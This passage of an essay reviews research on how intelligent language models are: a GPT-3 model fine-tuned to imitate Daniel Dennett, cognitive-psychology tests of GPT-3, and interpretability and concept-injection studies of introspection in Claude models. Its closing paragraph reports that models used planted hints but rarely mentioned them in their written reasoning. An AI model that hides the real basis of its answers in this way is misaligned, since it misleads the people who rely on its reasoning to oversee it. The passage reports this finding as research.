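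Philosophers still disagree about how intelligent language models are, even though the models are much better now. In February 2026, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, asked readers about an article in which Eddy Chen, David Danks and two colleagues answered yes. The first respondent, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, thought LLMs had reached that level more than two years earlier, while the second wrote, "No, of course not. For god's sake."

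## What controlled tests have shown since

### Passing for Daniel Dennett

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes a 2022 test of whether GPT-3 could write like a philosopher when nobody picked its best attempts. The researchers fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Fine-tuning shifts a model's predictions towards the style and content of the new texts. The researchers asked Dennett ten questions, on subjects such as God, the self and whether animals suffer, and he wrote answers of 40 to 122 words. Then they collected four answers to each question from the model. The prompt was just the question, labelled as an interviewer's, followed by Dennett's name and a colon.

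They used a length rule to select outputs. If Dennett's answer had *N* words, they discarded any output shorter than *N* − 5 words and cut longer ones at the first full stop after that point. They dropped two more outputs, one for describing Dennett in the third person and one because it might cause offense, but none for being poor philosophy. Eight of the questions took at most six attempts each. The other two, where Dennett had written longer answers, took 16 and 22. In his blog post *Results* (2022), Eric Schwitzgebel admitted to three mistakes in applying the length rule and said that leaving out the three affected questions would make no material difference.

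The rule is also a form of selection, since outputs that stop early may differ from longer ones in more than length. But anyone can see how the rule worked and how many attempts it took, which is not true of Millière's letter.

The participants were 25 experts on Dennett's work, 302 readers of Schwitzgebel's blog and 98 paid participants with no special background. They tried to pick out Dennett's answer from among four by the model, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They also rated from 1 to 5 how much each answer resembled what Dennett might say. The paid participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, answered five of the questions and looked for "the actual human philosopher" instead.

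| Group | Correct picks | Average rating, Dennett's answers | Average rating, GPT-3's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Blog readers | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Paid participants | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The researchers had predicted that the experts would be right at least 80% of the time. None of the 25 experts got all ten questions right, and only one got nine. The blog readers did about as well as the experts, perhaps because more than half of them had advanced degrees in philosophy. The paid participants did not score significantly better than chance.

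One way to read the experts' 51% is to suppose that they either recognized Dennett's answer or guessed at random among the five. If they recognized it a fraction *k* of the time, then

*k* + 0.2(1 − *k*) = 0.51,

which makes *k* about 0.39. This is too simple, because an expert can often rule out one or two answers without recognizing the right one. It does suggest that the experts were sure of Dennett's voice less often than the score implies.

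Some of the experts' errors had more to do with Dennett than with GPT-3. Asked whether we could build a robot with beliefs, Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five experts chose this answer, while eleven chose a GPT-3 output that credited some existing robots with beliefs. That output fits Dennett's early work better, and he later wished he had added a sentence to his own answer. Other questions were too easy because Dennett called the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model mostly used surnames. Experts did best on the questions about these two.

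The model also made mistakes that Dennett would not have made. One output gave the publication date of his book *Freedom Evolves* as next year, though it had come out in 2003. Another contradicted itself in consecutive sentences, first denying and then affirming that you can treat a dog badly. No expert chose 9 of the 40 outputs. The other outputs seldom copied Dennett's sentences. Schwitzgebel and colleagues searched for strings of six or more words that the outputs shared with the training texts and found 21, mostly stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of".

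This test is much better evidence that GPT-3 could produce passable philosophical prose than the letter is. We know the prompt and the rule for discarding outputs, and the judges did not know which answers came from a machine. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's blog suggested that if an expert had picked the best quarter of the outputs, the other experts might have done barely better than chance. Schwitzgebel agreed that their score would probably have fallen, but doubted it would have fallen that far.

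However, the test measured resemblance to Dennett, and a paragraph can resemble his work without containing a good argument. The outputs were at most 146 words long, too short to show whether the model could sustain a line of thought. Dennett had also written about the questions for decades, so the model did not have to deal with an unfamiliar objection. GPT-3 did have to in its letter, and its main criticism there was misdirected. The model also had extra training on Dennett's work, so the result doesn't show how well the ordinary GPT-3 would have done.

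Schwitzgebel and colleagues stressed that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge can keep asking questions. They assumed that experts would have reliably distinguished the model from Dennett in a proper conversation. They also denied that the model had Dennett's opinions about consciousness, God or anything else.

### Competence beneath the prose

Psychologists have standard tests of whether someone reasoned their way to a good answer. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, with a setting that made its answers deterministic. They began with twelve short problems from well-known experiments. GPT-3 got six right and made common human mistakes on the other six. For example, given a description of an outspoken and politically active woman called Linda, it answered that she was more likely to be a bank teller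 and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but most people choose the same answer.

These problems are famous, so GPT-3's training data probably included them or similar ones. Small changes to them often made it answer incorrectly. In one problem, a person sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must say which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. GPT-3 solved this problem, which most people get wrong. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in a different order, it chose the two letters, A and K, even though turning over K can't test a rule about vowels.

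The researchers therefore generated new problems by computer. GPT-3 chose between gambles better than chance, though not as well as people, and it earned more than people in a game of repeated choices between two options with unknown payoffs. Unlike people, it didn't try the less familiar option more often when it had more rounds left to use what it learned.

GPT-3 failed a test of causal reasoning about substances in wine casks. In the first case, substance A causes both B and C. If you find B in a cask, A is probably there, and so C probably is too. If you put B in yourself, you learn nothing about C. In the second case, B causes A, which causes C, so finding B and adding B are equally good reasons to expect C. People make this distinction, but GPT-3 made the same predictions in both cases, so it was not using the information about what caused what. Binz and Schulz concluded that its partly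 correct answers in the first case were probably accidental.

These are results about a model from 2022, and they are no guide to what models can do now. For more recent models, the closest evidence comes from looking inside them. As a model processes a text, it represents it as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates through a series of layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to translate the activations of Anthropic's Claude models into words. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. Leaving out some rescaling, their method then scores every word, or part of a word, in the model's vocabulary by

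scores = *W* × *J* × *h*,

where *h* is the activations at the chosen layer, *J* is the average effect on the final layer, and *W* is the table of numbers that the model uses to turn its final layer into predictions. A high score means that the activations tend to make the model produce that word, now or later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At the middle layers "spider" scored highly, though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the component of the activations that stood for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such problems, swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. So these models often reach an answer through an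 intermediate step. The researchers did not repeat the problems that Binz and Schulz used, so their results don't show how often Claude would answer wrongly if the cards were reordered.

In another experiment, they showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". Asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. More generally, when they suppressed the components that the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. So even in a model that can reason, fluent prose may depend little on the parts that do the reasoning.

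### Checking what a model reports about itself

Nobody could compare what GPT-3 wrote about itself in the letter with its internal state. Researchers can now get around this by changing the state themselves and seeing whether the model's description changes with it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in work that the company published in October 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state to count as introspective:

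1. The description is accurate.
2. It depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
3. The dependence is internal. The model does not work out its state by reading what it has already written.
4. The model registers the fact about its state before describing it, and does not merely turn an impulse to say a word into that word.

A model that calls itself a transformer meets the first condition but may fail the second, because it may only be repeating what it learned in training.

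To test the second condition, Lindsey injected concepts into the models. He recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average of its activations for other words. The result was a list of numbers that roughly represented bread. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added these numbers to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the right concept.

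Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model more inclined to say yes, and found no such effect on unrelated questions whose answer was no.

The earlier calculation about GPT-3's denial of consciousness now has a counterpart with real figures. No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If the odds of an injection were even to begin with, a correct report from Opus 4.1 raises them by a factor of at least

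0.20 / 0.03 ≈ 6.7.

If the model doesn't report an injected concept, the odds that one was injected fall only to about 0.8 times what they were, because the model misses most injections. Its silence is therefore very weak evidence that nothing was injected, though its correct reports are good evidence of an injection. In one trial with the concept "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied noticing a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

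These results cover only a narrow kind of statement. Some of the successful answers also described feelings about the injected concept, which the experiment could not confirm. The model also did much worse without a hint about injections. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

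In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence unrelated to bread, forced the answer to be "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread while it was processing the sentence, it tended to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the forced answer did not have this effect, so the model was checking the word against something in its earlier state.

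Other researchers have had mixed results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues, studied models whose internals are public. According to Macar's summary on LessWrong, the models detected injections at modest rates with no false alarms. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, lacked the ability, and it appeared during later training on preferences between answers. Lindsey's own base models also failed. This matters for the letter because the GPT-3 of July 2020 had not had this later training. Lindsey advised Macar and Yang, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

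Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also repeated the experiment on large public models. They found that a model could often detect that something was off without identifying what, and that it then tended to name a common, concrete thing. If this is right, much of what looks like a report on a particular thought is a guess, made when the model has detected only that something is off. Opus 4.1 did name the right concept in a fifth of its answers, so this explanation may fit some models better than others.

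*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports an even weaker result. When the researchers simply asked the model whether they had injected a concept, an injection raised the probability of "Yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. A "Yes" would therefore multiply the odds that they had injected a concept by only 1.5, and the model would almost never give that answer.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for which part of its internal state a model can report. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It named soccer, but after they swapped "soccer" for "rugby" in its activations, it named rugby. They then split the model's representation of each concept into the part that the Jacobian lens picks out and the rest. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%.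 The model could apparently report only a small part of what it represented.

The lens finds these components by their effect on the model's words, so it's unsurprising that they affect what the model says. The comparison with the remainder is more informative, because the remainder carried most of the representation and still had little effect. Naming rugby after such a swap is not enough to count as introspection under Lindsey's fourth condition, since the swap may simply have given the model an impulse to say "rugby". Gurnee and colleagues took no position on whether models have subjective experience, and noted that their lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

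Injections are also unnatural, and some evidence from ordinary self-reports is less favorable. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained to predict it. But as Lindsey reports, Siyuan Song and colleagues argued that any model predicts similar models well, and that a model is simply most similar to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that calls the overall evidence mixed, describes another of Song's tests, which compared models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

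The survey also covers experiments on the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer. Researchers planted hints to the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of cases, so the written reasoning would usually have misled a reader about where the answer came from.
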